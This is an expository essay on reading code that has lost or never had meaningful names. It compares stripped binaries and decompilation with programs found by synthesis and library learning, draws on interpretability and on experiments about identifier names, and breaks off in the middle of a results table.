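# Binary reverse engineering as a model for reading unnamed machine-generated code

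## Compiled programs and programs found by search

Binary reverse engineering means finding out what a program does, how it does it and what it is for when the source code is missing. Analysts usually work from a binary, the machine-code form of a program that a processor runs. They read binaries to study malware, look for security holes and keep old programs running after their source code has been lost. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering*, define reverse engineering in general as extracting knowledge from an artifact to deduce its design, function and operation.

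Automated search can produce a program that meets a specification, fits a set of examples or earns a high score. The result may be readable source code in which every function has a name like `f17` and nobody planned the division into parts. Its reader lacks some of the same information as the reader of a binary, even though the program may never have been compiled. Reverse engineers have decades of practice with code that has lost its names, but how much of that practice carries over depends on what is missing in each case.

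### What compilation discards

A compiler translates source code into machine code in stages, and each stage drops something. It first parses the text into an abstract syntax tree, a nested representation of statements and expressions. *DIRE* (Lacomis, Yin and colleagues, 2019), a paper on restoring variable names, points out that comments do not reach the tree. The compiler then turns the tree into an intermediate representation, a simpler language for its internal use. In this step, according to its manual, the widely used open-source compiler GCC breaks most expressions into pieces with no more than three operands, stores partial results in temporary variables, removes the nesting of scopes and replaces control structures with conditional jumps. `for` loops, `while` loops and `if` statements all become jumps between labelled places in the code.

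Optimization moves the code further from what the programmer wrote. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026) lists inlining, loop unrolling, register allocation and instruction scheduling among the causes. Inlining copies the body of a function into the places that call it, so a unit that the programmer separated and named may disappear. According to *Beyond the C* (2022), compilers also leave out code that they can prove unreachable, and add code for exceptions or bounds checks that corresponds to nothing in the source. In machine code, types survive mainly as sizes and offsets. A field called `price`, for example, becomes the four bytes at offset 4 in a record. Local variables become registers or slots in memory, and the processor doesn't need their names.

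Comments and loops disappear as a by-product of compiling, but the loss of function names is largely the publisher's choice. The compiler writes a symbol table, which links the names of functions and global variables to addresses, and it can add debugging information on request. According to Lacomis and colleagues, the common debugging format, DWARF, can hold the positions of functions, the types of variables, identifiers (the names of functions, variables, types and fields) and the structures that the programmer defined. Publishers often remove both the symbol table and the debugging information before release, which leaves a stripped binary. The standard tool for this on Linux is GNU strip. According to its Debian manual page, it discards all symbols from a file and has a separate option for removing only the debugging ones. The names of functions in shared libraries generally survive,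 because the operating system looks them up when the program starts.

### Disassembly and decompilation

A disassembler lists a binary's machine instructions in assembly code, a readable notation. A decompiler, such as Hex-Rays or Ghidra, goes further and produces code resembling a high-level language, usually C. *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* (2026) describes the usual sequence. The decompiler loads the file, works out its sections, disassembles the instructions and translates them into an intermediate representation that makes registers, memory and side effects explicit. It groups the instructions into straight-line runs and draws a graph of the possible jumps between them. Further analyses infer variables, types, parameters and function boundaries. Finally, the decompiler turns the graph into `if`, `while` and `switch` statements, with a `goto` wherever none of these fits, and prints the result. Errors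 can enter at the start, because even telling code from data is among the hard problems listed in *Beyond the C*.

No decompiler can guarantee recovering the original source, because many different sources compile to the same binary. Lacomis and colleagues show a `for` loop and a `while` loop, with different variable names, that compile to identical assembly code. The decompiler has to choose between them using rules of thumb about what looks idiomatic. *SoK* (Kohli, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a survey of source recovery with language models, therefore describes the practical goal as code that behaves the same and that a person can read.

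*Augmenting Decompiler Output with Learned Variable Names and Types* (2021) observes that the layout of data in memory limits which types a variable can have, so a tool can at least rule some out. Nothing comparable limits the variable's name, so a conventional decompiler prints a placeholder that carries no information about purpose. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (2026) gives typical examples of placeholders: `uVar1` for a variable, `undefined4` or `_DWORD` for a type that the analysis left open, and labels beginning with `DAT_` for data. These are ugly, but they show the reader which parts are unresolved.

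Some generated names hint at what a variable holds. In an example from *Symbol Preference Aware Generative Models for Recovering Variable Names from Stripped Binary* (2023), the decompiler IDA Pro named one variable `v29`, a pure placeholder, and another `n`, which it derived from a call to a library function. The name `n` suggests some kind of length, and the programmer had called that variable `ip_hdrlen`, the length of an internet packet's header.

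### One function in three forms

The example that follows is constructed: no compiler, decompiler or synthesizer produced it. A shop keeps a list of records, each with three four-byte integers for an item number, a price and a quantity. A programmer writes this function in C:

```c
/* value of everything still in stock */
int stock_value(const struct item *items, int count) {
    int total = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < count; i++)
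        if (items[i].quantity > 0)
            total += items[i].price * items[i].quantity;
    return total;
}
```

After compilation and stripping, a conventional decompiler might give back something like this:

```c
int sub_1139(long a1, int a2) {
    int v1 = 0, v2 = 0;
    while (v2 < a2) {
        if (*(int *)(a1 + 8) > 0)
            v1 += *(int *)(a1 + 4) * *(int *)(a1 + 8);
        a1 += 12;
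        v2 += 1;
    }
    return v1;
}
```

A patient reader can work out that `a1` is an address that advances twelve bytes at a time, so the function is going through a list of twelve-byte records. It multiplies two fields of each record and adds up the products, skipping records whose second field of the two is not positive. The only trace of the item number is a four-byte gap, and nothing in the code shows that the function concerns a shop, its stock or money.

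A synthesizer's library might hold a function of similar behaviour in this form:

```
f3(a, b) = fold(b, 0, (c, d) -> c + a(d))
f9(a)    = if a[2] > 0 then a[1] * a[2] else 0
f17(a)   = f3(f9, a)
```

Here `fold` is a built-in operation that goes through the list `b` one element at a time, updating a running value that starts at 0. (The behaviour is similar but not identical: `f17` takes a list that knows its own length, and its numbers may have no upper limit, unlike a C `int`.) There are no addresses to decode. `f3` adds up the results of any function over any list, and a programmer would soon rename it accordingly. `f9` is harder to name. It multiplies two fields and returns zero when one of them is not positive, which fits the value of a line of stock and an hourly wage times the hours worked equally well.

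### Program synthesis and library learning

Program synthesis is the automatic search for a program that satisfies a specification. Gulwani, Polozov and Singh, in *Program Synthesis*, describe the specification as an expression of what the user intends and the space of candidate programs as typically enormous. Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Introduction to Program Synthesis*, uses search to distinguish a synthesizer from a compiler. A compiler applies transformation rules on a fixed schedule, whereas a synthesizer has to discover how to do the task, though he grants that the distinction is less clear for some optimizing compilers. *Modelling Program Spaces in Program Synthesis with Constraints* (2025) describes a common setup in which the user supplies pairs of inputs and outputs, and a grammar fixes how expressions may combine. The search then expands partial programs rule by rule, up to a limit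 on depth or size, until one of them reproduces every pair. FlashFill in Microsoft Excel is a familiar product of this kind. It derives a small program from a few cells the user has filled in and applies it to the rest of the data. Examples seldom identify a single program, however. If the only example maps 2 to 4, then x + 2, x + x and x × x all pass, and the search may return any of them. Solar-Lezama calls this under-specification and asks how a system can tell which of the passing programs the user wanted.

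Library learning takes a collection of programs and turns fragments that recur in them into new functions. *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example in which three arithmetic programs each contain an expression that adds 3 to a product. The paper's tool, Stitch, extracts the shared pattern as a two-argument function, `fn0`, and rewrites the three programs to call it. Stitch scores each candidate fragment roughly by its size multiplied by the number of places where it fits, which favours functions that are neither too specific nor too general. The functions have serial numbers for names, and over repeated rounds later ones call earlier ones, as `f17` calls `f3` and `f9`. The technique is in current use well beyond toy arithmetic. DreamCoder, an earlier synthesis system, used it to make later searches easier, and *Numerical Superoptimization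 for Library Learning* (2026) describes a tool that applies it to numerical code.

These systems choose functions for how well they compress programs, which doesn't guarantee that a person would recognize the functions. *babble* (Cao, Kunkel and colleagues, 2022) opens with an example in which a single learned function, `f0`, shrinks three drawing programs from 208 elements to 72, including the library. `f0` draws a regular polygon at a given scale, an idea a person would recognize. Cao and colleagues then remove some steps that have no effect on the drawings, such as scaling a figure by one. A method that compares only the wording of the programs now learns a different function, one that draws a polygon without the scaling, and ends with 81 elements. The tool built by Cao and colleagues also takes in equations, and with the rule that scaling by one changes nothing, it finds `f0` again.

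So the boundary between learned functions can depend on how a program happens to be written, at least in the simpler methods. The match with human ideas should also be discounted somewhat. Cao and colleagues suspect that those idle steps were there because the drawings had been generated from human-designed building blocks such as "scaled polygon". If so, the tool recovered an idea that a person had put in. Programs found by search need not contain any such idea.

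Designers of these tools can make them favour readable code. *ReLay* (2026), which learns libraries from programs for laying out analog circuits, limits each learned function to eight parameters and keeps it only if at least three programs from three independent design groups use it. These limits favour functions that record a practice shared among designers, but they don't give the functions names.

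### Three jobs and four kinds of code

A reverse engineer with a stripped binary has to restore its structure, restore its names and work out its purpose. Structure covers functions, loops, branches and data types. Purpose is why the code exists, which may mean what its author wanted, what it contributes to the larger program or what specification the program had to meet.

Research on decompilation treats these jobs separately and uses different tools for them. Shimane and colleagues sorted 394 studies by the part of the process each addresses. For recovering loops and branches, they count 28 studies that use classical program analysis and one that uses a trained model. Studies of name recovery rely mostly on machine learning, because the binary doesn't determine the names and a model has to predict them from habits in other code. None of the eight stages in their scheme covers purpose. Hu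 and colleagues do include it, as the highest level of reverse engineering, above disassembly, decompilation, and tracing which parts of a program call which.

A synthesized program in source form already shows where each function begins, what it calls and where it branches, so the reader doesn't have to recover its structure. That structure may be poor, but there is no earlier, better version to restore. Only evidence about names and purpose therefore applies directly to such code. An analyst who takes a day to understand a stripped binary may spend most of it on wrong types and tangled jumps, so the total time doesn't show how much the missing names slowed the work. Experiments that change only the identifiers in source code are much closer to the situation of someone reading `f17`.

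The naming task also differs. For a stripped binary, the task is name recovery, which means predicting the identifiers the original programmer used. Researchers can check these predictions by compiling a program whose names they know. A part like `f17` in a program found by search never had another name, so the task is name assignment. The reader has to choose a useful identifier and has no original to check it against.

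| Kind of code | Did names once exist? | Did an author have a purpose? | Did someone try to hide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled human code | Yes; compilation and stripping removed most of them | Yes | Usually not, beyond stripping |
| Malware | Usually | Yes | Often |
| Synthesized programs | No, apart from the built-in operations of the language | Not for the individual parts; a person set the specification or the score | No |
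| Code written by a language model | Yes, and they are still in the source | A person made the request; the model chose the parts | Not normally |

Malware is the kind of compiled program that reverse engineers know best, but experience with it only partly carries over to code found by search. Hu and colleagues name three countermeasures that analysts have to overcome: obfuscation, which rewrites code so that it is hard to follow; packing, which compresses or encrypts a program until it runs; and anti-debugging, which detects or disrupts the analyst's tools. Skill in defeating these is of little use on a synthesized program, because nobody is hiding anything there. Malware analysts can also reason from what an attacker would want, such as stolen passwords or lasting access to the machine, whereas someone reading `f9` can at best ask what the search was rewarding.

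Code that a language model writes presents nearly the opposite problem. Its names are conventional and readable, and the reader has to decide whether to believe them. Kohli and colleagues report that a language model used as a decompiler also produces idiomatic function names, even for stripped code, sometimes while subtly changing the program's behaviour.

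## What code alone can tell a reader

Different source programs can compile to the same assembly code, as the `for` and `while` loops did. A person or tool working backwards from the assembly can at best judge which of the possible sources the programmer most likely wrote.

### Two purposes for one line of code

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows what such a judgement depends on:

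P(name | code) ∝ P(code | name) × P(name)

In Bayes' rule, P(name | code) ∝ P(code | name) P(name), the left side is the probability that a function had a certain name, given its code. P(code | name) is the likelihood, or how often a function with that name would contain this code. P(name) is the prior, or how common the name is regardless of the code. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the rule ranks candidate names.

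Take a function that receives `a` and `b` and returns `a*b/100`. It could compute the tax on a price or the discount on it. For these two candidates the rule becomes:

P(tax | code) / P(discount | code) = [P(code | tax) / P(code | discount)] × [P(tax) / P(discount)]

A programmer would write the same line for either purpose, so the two likelihoods are equal and the first fraction on the right is 1. If tax functions are three times as common as discount functions in this kind of software, the odds favor tax by three to one before the reader opens the function, and studying the line, however long, doesn't change them.

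The argument depends on the premise that both purposes predict the same code. That is often close to true of a single line, but less so as the reader sees more of the program. For example, the calling function might subtract the result from the price. If nine in ten discount functions are used this way and only one in twenty tax functions (invented figures, like the three to one), the likelihood ratio is 18 to 1 for discount. Combined with the prior of 3 to 1 for tax, that gives odds of 6 to 1 for discount. Text strings, constants and calls to known libraries can shift the odds in the same way. Such recognizable cues to what code does are called beacons.

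However, context only helps if it differs between the possible purposes. If the caller is also unnamed arithmetic, the reader faces the same ambiguity there. For instance, `f17` only adds up the results of `f9`, so it doesn't show whether `f9` computes stock values or wages. A program with no beacons at all may stay ambiguous as a whole.

### Where the prior comes from

For code that people wrote, the prior comes from their habits. According to *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness* (2017), Hindle and colleagues provided the first empirical evidence of how regular those habits are. They trained n-gram models, which predict the next word from the few words before it, on software instead of English. *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language* (2021) reports that a code-suggestion tool based on their model brought keystroke savings of up to 61% over the one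 built into Eclipse, a programming environment. The survey describes a broader "naturalness hypothesis", which holds that software is a form of human communication, so large collections of it have statistical patterns like those of natural language, and tools can exploit these patterns.

Code is more regular than prose. *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019) cites measurements suggesting that it is 8 to 16 times more predictable than English. *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* (2018) found that Java remained significantly more repetitive than English even after allowing for its strict grammar in several ways. Some of the remaining regularity probably arises because programmers write for other people. Speakers tend to choose predictable wording, which psycholinguistic research used in the 2019 paper links to easier production and comprehension. The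 2018 paper adds that code is unlikely to last if a team can't understand and maintain it.

A synthesizer is under no such pressure, so a prior learned from human code may mislead someone who applies it to the output of a search. *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (2015) examined 8,296 bug-fixing changes from ten projects and found that language models assigned significantly lower probability to the faulty code, an effect that shrank after the fix. The same models also assign low probability to any kind of code that was rare or absent in their training data. Correct code found by search could therefore look like a mistake because it is unfamiliar.

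Other sources could supply a prior for synthesized programs. The specification narrows the field a great deal. For example, if the search ran on a shop's records, wages become an unlikely reading of `f9`. People chose the names of the built-in operations, and the tasks may contain human ideas, as the drawings behind the learned polygon function probably did. Unlike with a human author, anyone who has the synthesizer can also run it again. A researcher with access to it and to tasks like the original ones could run it on a thousand tasks with known specifications, count how often a fragment shaped like `f9` appears for each kind of task, and estimate the likelihoods directly. This would connect fragments with specifications, but someone would still have to find an English word for the connection.

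In name recovery, the left side of Bayes' rule, P(name | code), is the probability that a programmer typed this name. A function like `f17` never had a name, so there is no such event to assign a probability to. Name assignment needs a different test, such as whether the name gives the next reader correct expectations about what the function does, and several names may pass it. In a name-recovery experiment, `weighted_sum` can count as wrong because the programmer wrote `total_cost`, even if a reader would have found either name helpful. Accuracy figures from such experiments therefore don't measure success at name assignment.

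### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, states that for any non-trivial property of the function a program computes, no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether it has that property. The function means the program's results for every input, including whether it gives a result at all. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. People sometimes cite the theorem in discussions like this one as proof that no one can find out what programs do.

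The proof relies on the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program stops on a given input. Turing had already proved that no algorithm solves it for every program and input. Suppose an algorithm could decide, for any program, whether it computes `a*b/100`. For any program M and input x, we could write a wrapper that runs M on x, discards the result and then returns `a*b/100`. The wrapper computes the percentage if M stops on x, and never returns if M runs forever. Applying the algorithm to the wrapper would therefore reveal whether M stops on x, which would solve the halting problem, so the algorithm can't exist.

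The theorem rules out one general procedure for all programs, but a reader can often settle a question about a particular program with a short argument. For example, `f17` always finishes on a finite list because `fold` visits each element once and `f9` contains no loop. The theorem also assumes a language that can express every computable function. Some synthesizers search much smaller languages in which every program stops, and the theorem doesn't apply to those in its usual form. Practical limits remain, since checking a function of two 32-bit integers on every possible pair of inputs would take nearly 600 years at a billion pairs a second.

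Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a function's purpose. It covers properties that two programs must share if they compute the same function, and the tax function and the discount function can have identical code but different purposes. A reader could learn which one the code is from a note by the shop's accountant, but not from a perfect oracle that answered every question about the code's behaviour.

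### Programs that stay opaque in full view

Cryptographers have asked how much someone can learn from a program's text that they couldn't learn by running it. Their interest goes back to the beginnings of public-key encryption. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010) quotes a passage in which Diffie and Hellman propose a "one-way compiler", which would turn a readable program into incomprehensible machine code. Diffie and Hellman thought this plausible because anyone who had tried to work out someone else's machine-language program knew how hard it was.

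Barak and colleagues define an ideal obfuscator as a tool that keeps a program's function unchanged and hides everything else. Anything someone could efficiently compute from the obfuscated text, they could also compute by submitting inputs and looking at the outputs. They prove that no tool can do this for all programs, assuming basic cryptography works. A simplified version of the argument uses two programs that contain the same secret key and password. The first returns the password when it receives the key, and zero otherwise. The second takes a program as input, runs it on the key and outputs 1 if it returns the password. Someone who can only submit inputs will almost never hit on the key, so the first program looks like one that always returns zero. But anyone who has the text, however scrambled, can feed the first program to the second and get a 1.

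So for some programs, the text always reveals more than the behaviour does. Barak and colleagues admit that their examples are somewhat contrived, and their result does not rule out weaker kinds of hiding. One of these, indistinguishability obfuscation, requires that if two programs of the same size compute the same function, no efficient method can tell their obfuscated versions apart. In *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020) gave a construction whose security rests on assumptions they consider well founded. If these hold, someone could publish the whole text of an obfuscated sorting program, and no feasible analysis would show which of two equally long sorting programs it was made from.

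A program can therefore remain opaque even when the reader has its complete text. But these programs were deliberately made opaque, and the theory gives no reason to think that an ordinary search produces anything as hard to read. Barak and colleagues remark in passing that "total unintelligibility is the natural state of computer programs" and that programmers have to work hard to keep their code out of it. This is the more relevant worry, because nobody has done that work on a synthesized program.

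### Three senses of intent

The intent behind a piece of code can mean the author's purpose, the code's role in the program or its specification. The author might have written `stock_value` to give an insurer a figure. The function's role might be to supply a total that another function prints on a balance sheet, and its specification might be a set of records with the correct totals. In human code the three usually match, more or less, and a bug is often a mismatch between them.

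Nobody had a purpose in mind for `f9`, though somebody wanted something from the program as a whole. `f9` still has a role, because `f17` depends on it and would fail without it. The specification may be more likely to survive than it is for human code, because a search can't run without explicit examples or a score. A reverse engineer with a commercial binary rarely has anything so exact. But the specification describes the whole program, not its parts, and it may leave a lot open, as the single example mapping 2 to 4 did.

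Library learning makes a function's purpose even harder to identify, because the system keeps functions that shorten several programs at once. `f9` might value stock in one program and compute wages in another, in which case it would have two roles and no single purpose.

The design stance explains a thing by what it is designed to do. McCarthy (1990), in *Taking the Design Stance to Language and Intentionality*, traces the idea to Daniel Dennett's work of 1971 and contrasts it with the physical stance, which explains a system by the physical interactions of its parts, and the intentional stance, which uses beliefs and goals. Dennett (1990), in *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, argues that interpreters can largely do without the designer, because how well a thing would perform a task is evidence of whether it was made for that task. The Antikythera mechanism, an assembly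 of bronze gears from an ancient Greek shipwreck, was found without instructions. Scholars concluded that it modelled the motions of the planets because calculations from its wheels showed that it would have done so accurately by the astronomy of its time. The historian John Fitchen rejected an older theory that a device called a cerce had served as movable staging for building cathedral vaults, because when fully extended it would have been too weak and would have left irregularities in the vaults that nobody finds there. He concluded that it was an adjustable template.

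Dennett considers the inventor of a device "just another user", who may know more about it than others do but has no final say about what it is for. A reader of synthesized code can therefore ask what `f17` would be good at, even with no inventor to consult. That question doesn't settle the purpose of `a*b/100`, which works equally well for calculating a tax or a discount.

The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin objected to this style of reasoning in biology because one can always make up a story in which a feature is useful. Dennett replies that such stories lead to further predictions, and that the failures are informative. But he concedes that a biologist learns very little from a story that meets no resistance. Many stories about what a small function with few callers is for will likewise meet no resistance.

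Programs found by search pose a further difficulty. Dennett's method needs a process that selects features *for* what they do, which he distinguishes, following the philosopher Elliott Sober, from the mere selection *of* features. A search selects whole programs, which can include parts that did not help them get selected. For example, `f9` returns zero unless the field `a[2]` is positive. If that field was never negative in the examples, the check never changed a result, because multiplying by zero gives zero anyway. A search that doesn't penalize length may have kept the check by accident.

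The reader can test for this by deleting the check and recomputing the score. If the score falls, the check has a role, but a role that comes from a score is narrower than a purpose. A programmer who writes `quantity > 0` has presumably thought about negative quantities, perhaps because customers return goods, and a colleague can rely on that thought even if no negative quantity has ever been recorded. In `f9`, the same check is evidence about negative values only if the examples contained some. Selection for a score may well explain why a part is there, but the reader can't infer anything from it about cases the score never covered.

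Dennett would probably answer that human purposes are less definite than this suggests. He recalls umpiring a baseball game in which he signalled "out" with his thumb while shouting "safe", and says he couldn't tell which he had meant. The story shows that an author's intention can fail to settle a particular question, but not that programmers generally lack reasons for the checks they write, so the difference for untested inputs remains.

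Vermaas and colleagues split Dennett's design stance into an intentional designer stance, which appeals to a designer, and a teleological design stance, which appeals only to ends. Drawing on engineering, psychology and archaeology, they argue that people use both when they describe technical objects. A reader of human code can also use both, but a reader of a synthesized program can apply only the teleological stance to its parts.

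### McDermott's test

In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott recommended names like `f17` as a discipline for artificial intelligence researchers. His paper *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (McDermott, 1976) criticizes researchers who call the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" and so assume what they ought to prove. Such a researcher "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself" (quoted in Mitchell, 2021, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*). McDermott suggests that he call the loop "G0034" instead and see whether he can still convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding.

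Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Truly Part of You*, on the site Read the Sequences, describes the test using a program's small diagram of knowledge, which includes the statement HAPPINESS IS-A STATE-OF-MIND. McDermott suggests replacing STATE-OF-MIND with G1073, which makes the statement look much less impressive. Yudkowsky replaces every name and is left with `G1071(G1072,G1073)`, which could just as well be about hamburgers. He says that the names do not come back once they are deleted.

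That is true of this diagram because it contained only names, but code usually contains more. After the same renaming, `stock_value` still has its loop and its arithmetic, and a competent programmer could give it a reasonable name again, though not one that mentions a shop. McDermott's test thus separates what a program does by its structure from what its author said about it. A synthesized program has uninformative names from the start, so whatever a reader can work out about `f3` or `f17` does not come from a flattering label.

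The danger returns when the reader starts naming things. Someone who renames `f17` to `stock_value` has recorded a guess, and the next person may take it for a fact. The score that a search uses to select programs can also have a wishful name. Mitchell observes that AI researchers name benchmarks after abilities such as reading comprehension, though systems can do well on them through statistical shortcuts. A program selected for its "risk score" may not measure risk, so its reader should look up how the score was calculated.

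### The same comparison for neural networks

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out how trained neural networks compute their answers, have used binary reverse engineering as a model for some years. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah's note of June 2022, sets out the correspondences in a table. The table below repeats his pairs and adds a column for synthesized programs. Its last row comes from Olah's talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*. He says there that software usually goes from design document to source code to binary, whereas training goes directly from an objective to a network's parameters, with "never anything like source code in the middle".

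| | Compiled program | Neural network | Synthesized program |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reader has | Binary | Parameters | Source text with placeholder names |
| What runs it | Processor, virtual machine or interpreter | Network architecture | Interpreter, or compiler and processor |
| Its state while running | Memory | Activations of a layer | Arguments and intermediate values |
| What needs a meaning | Variable or memory location | Neuron or feature direction | Function or variable |
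| What came before | Design document, then source code | Training objective | Specification or score |

Olah argues that a statement such as `y = x + 5` means nothing until the reader knows what `x` and `y` are. A reverse engineer has to divide memory into variables and then work out what each one means. In a neural network, the division is the harder step, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A synthesized program is already divided into parts that a reader can pick out, as ordinary source code is, but its parts have no author, like those of a neural network.

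Olah says in the talk that he doesn't know much about reverse engineering normal software. Nanda's *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability* presents notes from a call with the reverse engineer Itay Yona. The notes confirm much of the comparison, but they also show that reverse engineering depends heavily on priors. Yona starts with strong expectations, makes educated guesses and looks for a few bits of data to narrow them down. He tries to think as the programmer would have, in C rather than assembly. If a block of code does a lot of floating-point multiplication and the program's image-handling code calls it, he assumes it is decompressing a picture.

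Running the program on chosen inputs and trying to break one's own hypotheses would work just as well on `f17`, but thinking like the programmer wouldn't. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) mentions a small network that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. The network used a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect. An analyst who expected it to use simple carries, as a person might, would have looked for the wrong thing.

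Drawing on the call, Nanda suggests studying small networks thoroughly, collecting the patterns that recur in them, and then scanning larger networks for the same patterns. This could partly replace the missing habits, though he considers a match non-rigorous evidence. For a synthesizer, counting how often fragments appear across known tasks would serve the same purpose.

Interpretability researchers also assign names. In the talk, Olah mentions a unit labeled only 4C447 in an image-recognition network. He and his colleagues generate a picture that strongly activates such a unit and use it much as a programmer uses a variable name, but he doesn't treat the picture as decisive evidence of what the unit does. For units that seemed to detect curves, the researchers also rewrote the whole circuit from scratch, based on their own understanding of it. They had no original name to compare with "curve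 detector", but they could check whether a part built to that description did the same job as the original.

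## Experiments that remove, restore or falsify names

If names contain information that the rest of the code doesn't, people should do worse on the same program once the names are removed. Experimenters can test this directly by changing the identifiers without changing the program's behaviour, then comparing how quickly and how well people complete a task with each version.

### Attacking a program without its names

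Ceccato, Di Penta and colleagues (2013), in *A Family of Experiments to Assess the Effectiveness and Efficiency of Source Code Obfuscation Techniques*, had 74 students act as attackers in five experiments. The targets were the client sides of two Java applications, a car-racing game and a chat program, each a little over 1,000 lines long. A tool gave the classes, fields and operations random names, and a decompiler turned the result back into Java source. For comparison, students also worked on decompiled code with its original names.

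Each student answered two questions about an application and made two changes to it. In the game, they had to give the width of the entrance to the refuelling box and find the lines that count laps. They then had to let the car cut across the middle of the track and stop it from using up fuel. The students had a short description of the application and could run it and use a debugger. In two of the five experiments, every student worked on one application with its original names and on the other with random names.

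| | Original names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, master's students | 11 of 18 | 8 of 20 |
| Correct answers, doctoral students | 23 of 38 | 27 of 44 |
| Mean time for a correct answer, master's students | 7.4 min | 19.0 min |
| Mean time for a correct answer, doctoral students | 4.8 min | 12.5 min |
| Successful changes, master's students | 15 of 18 | 8 of 20 |
| Successful changes, doctoral students | 33 of 38 | 24 of 40 |
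| Mean time for a successful change, master's students | 11.4 min | 14.8 min |
| Mean time for a successful change, doctoral students | 4.5 min | 9.9 min |

Removing the names didn't significantly reduce the number of correct answers, but the correct answers took about two and a half times as long. The odds of a successful change, however, were about seven times higher with the original names among the master's students and about four times higher among the doctoral students. The master's students' extra time on changes was not statistically significant. All these times exclude failed attempts.

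Ceccato and colleagues also tested opaque predicates, which are conditions that always come out the same way but are hard to work out. They guard branches of bogus code that never run. Opaque predicates roughly tripled the length of the applications but had no significant effect on success compared with clear code. Successful changes took longer, 8.6 minutes on average instead of 5.6. The two experiments that directly compared opaque predicates with missing names were mostly inconclusive, although bachelor's students needed 33 minutes for a correct answer without names and 18 minutes with bogus branches. At least in these applications, missing names hindered people as much as a large amount of bogus code, and possibly more.

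With practice, students answered questions more efficiently in their second session, but mainly on code that had kept its names. When the code had random names, the doctoral students also made more use of their programming environment's renaming command to put in names of their own.

Of the experiments with human readers described here, these come closest to reading a whole synthesized program, because the students had to find their way around 13 or 14 classes. They still had a good deal of help, since calls to Java's standard library kept their names and anyone who ran the game could see that it was about cars. A reader with a synthesized program's specification may know its purpose equally well, but the built-in operations of a small search language provide far fewer beacons than the Java library.

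### Words, abbreviations and letters

*Effective Identifier Names for Comprehension and Memory* (Lawrie, Morrell and colleagues, 2007) tests less extreme changes than random names, comparing full words with abbreviations and single letters. The researchers took twelve functions of 8 to 36 lines, half from textbooks and lecture notes and half from production code. They removed the comments and replaced each function's name with `fXX`. In a function that finds prime numbers, an array called `isPrimeNumber` became `isPriNum` in one version and `pn` in another. The 128 participants, about a quarter of them students, read each function for a minute or two and then described its purpose from memory. Two of the researchers graded the descriptions from 0 to 5.

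Full words led to the best descriptions, though their advantage over abbreviations was often not statistically significant. Names with fewer syllables were easier to remember, so Lawrie and colleagues think a well-chosen abbreviation is sometimes preferable. Their task is closer than most to the problem of `f17`, since participants had to state what an unnamed, uncommented function was for. But the single letters were the initials of the original words, so `p` and `pn` would have supported a reader's guess that the function dealt with primes.

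In *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend*, Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt (2017) compared identifiers that were full words, three-letter abbreviations or single letters. They assigned the letters alphabetically in order of appearance, so the letters gave no hint of the original names. Seventy-two professional C# developers, with an average of 14 years' programming experience, each looked for one error in each of six 15-line functions. Three functions contained a logical error, such as storing elements in the wrong positions when appending one list to another, and three contained a syntax error, such as a missing semicolon. The developers found 19% more logical errors per minute with full words than with letters or abbreviations, which didn't differ significantly from each other. Naming had no significant effect on the search for syntax errors, which a reader can find without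 understanding the code.

The 19% probably understates the effect of losing names altogether, because developers in the experiment could look up what each name meant. A comment above each function explained what the function was supposed to do and what every identifier stood for, such as `b` for the "collection of elements at the start". Developers spent more time on the comments when the code had letters or abbreviations, and they had to scroll back to the list of meanings because they saw only seven lines at a time. The experiment therefore measured the effect of having to look up meanings, but a reader who meets `f17` has no such list.

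Longer names can help even when the shorter ones are already words. In *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension* (Schankin, Berger and colleagues, 2018), 88 Java developers located logical errors about 14% faster with descriptive names of several words than with shorter, less descriptive ones. The effect was clear only among the more experienced developers.

*Meaningful Identifier Names* (2017) describes controlled experiments in which different variable names made no significant difference to people's ability to modify the same functions. This seems to conflict with the large effect on changes in the Java applications. Code size may explain some of the difference, because someone altering one function already knows where to look, whereas the students had to find the place first. Single letters can also carry meaning by convention, unlike a decompiler's `v29`.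 Programmers commonly use `i` in loops, and in a survey for the same paper they strongly associated certain other letters with particular types and meanings.

### Misleading names

An original name can be worse than a meaningless one. In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, Avidan and Feitelson (2017) gave nine professional developers six methods (functions that belong to a class) from production software, with either the original variable names or single letters. The names of parameters (values passed into a method) mattered more than the names of variables used only inside it. In three of the six methods, however, the original names made no significant difference, which Avidan and Feitelson attributed to poor or even misleading names. With nine participants, they could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Still, if programmers' own names can mislead, it is doubtful that a tool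 should aim to recover them exactly.

In a more recent experiment, the misleading names were deliberate. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, asked 50 computer science undergraduates to predict the output of short Python and JavaScript functions. The students had pencil and paper and could not run the code. Some versions had the original variable names and others had meaningless ones. A third set had plausible names from unrelated code, such as `smoothArea` for a function that computes a relative of the Fibonacci sequence. Over both languages together, accuracy barely moved, from 40% with the original names to 39% with meaningless names and 38% with misleading ones. The average hides opposite results in the two languages:

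| Names | JavaScript, correct | Python, correct |
|---|---|---|
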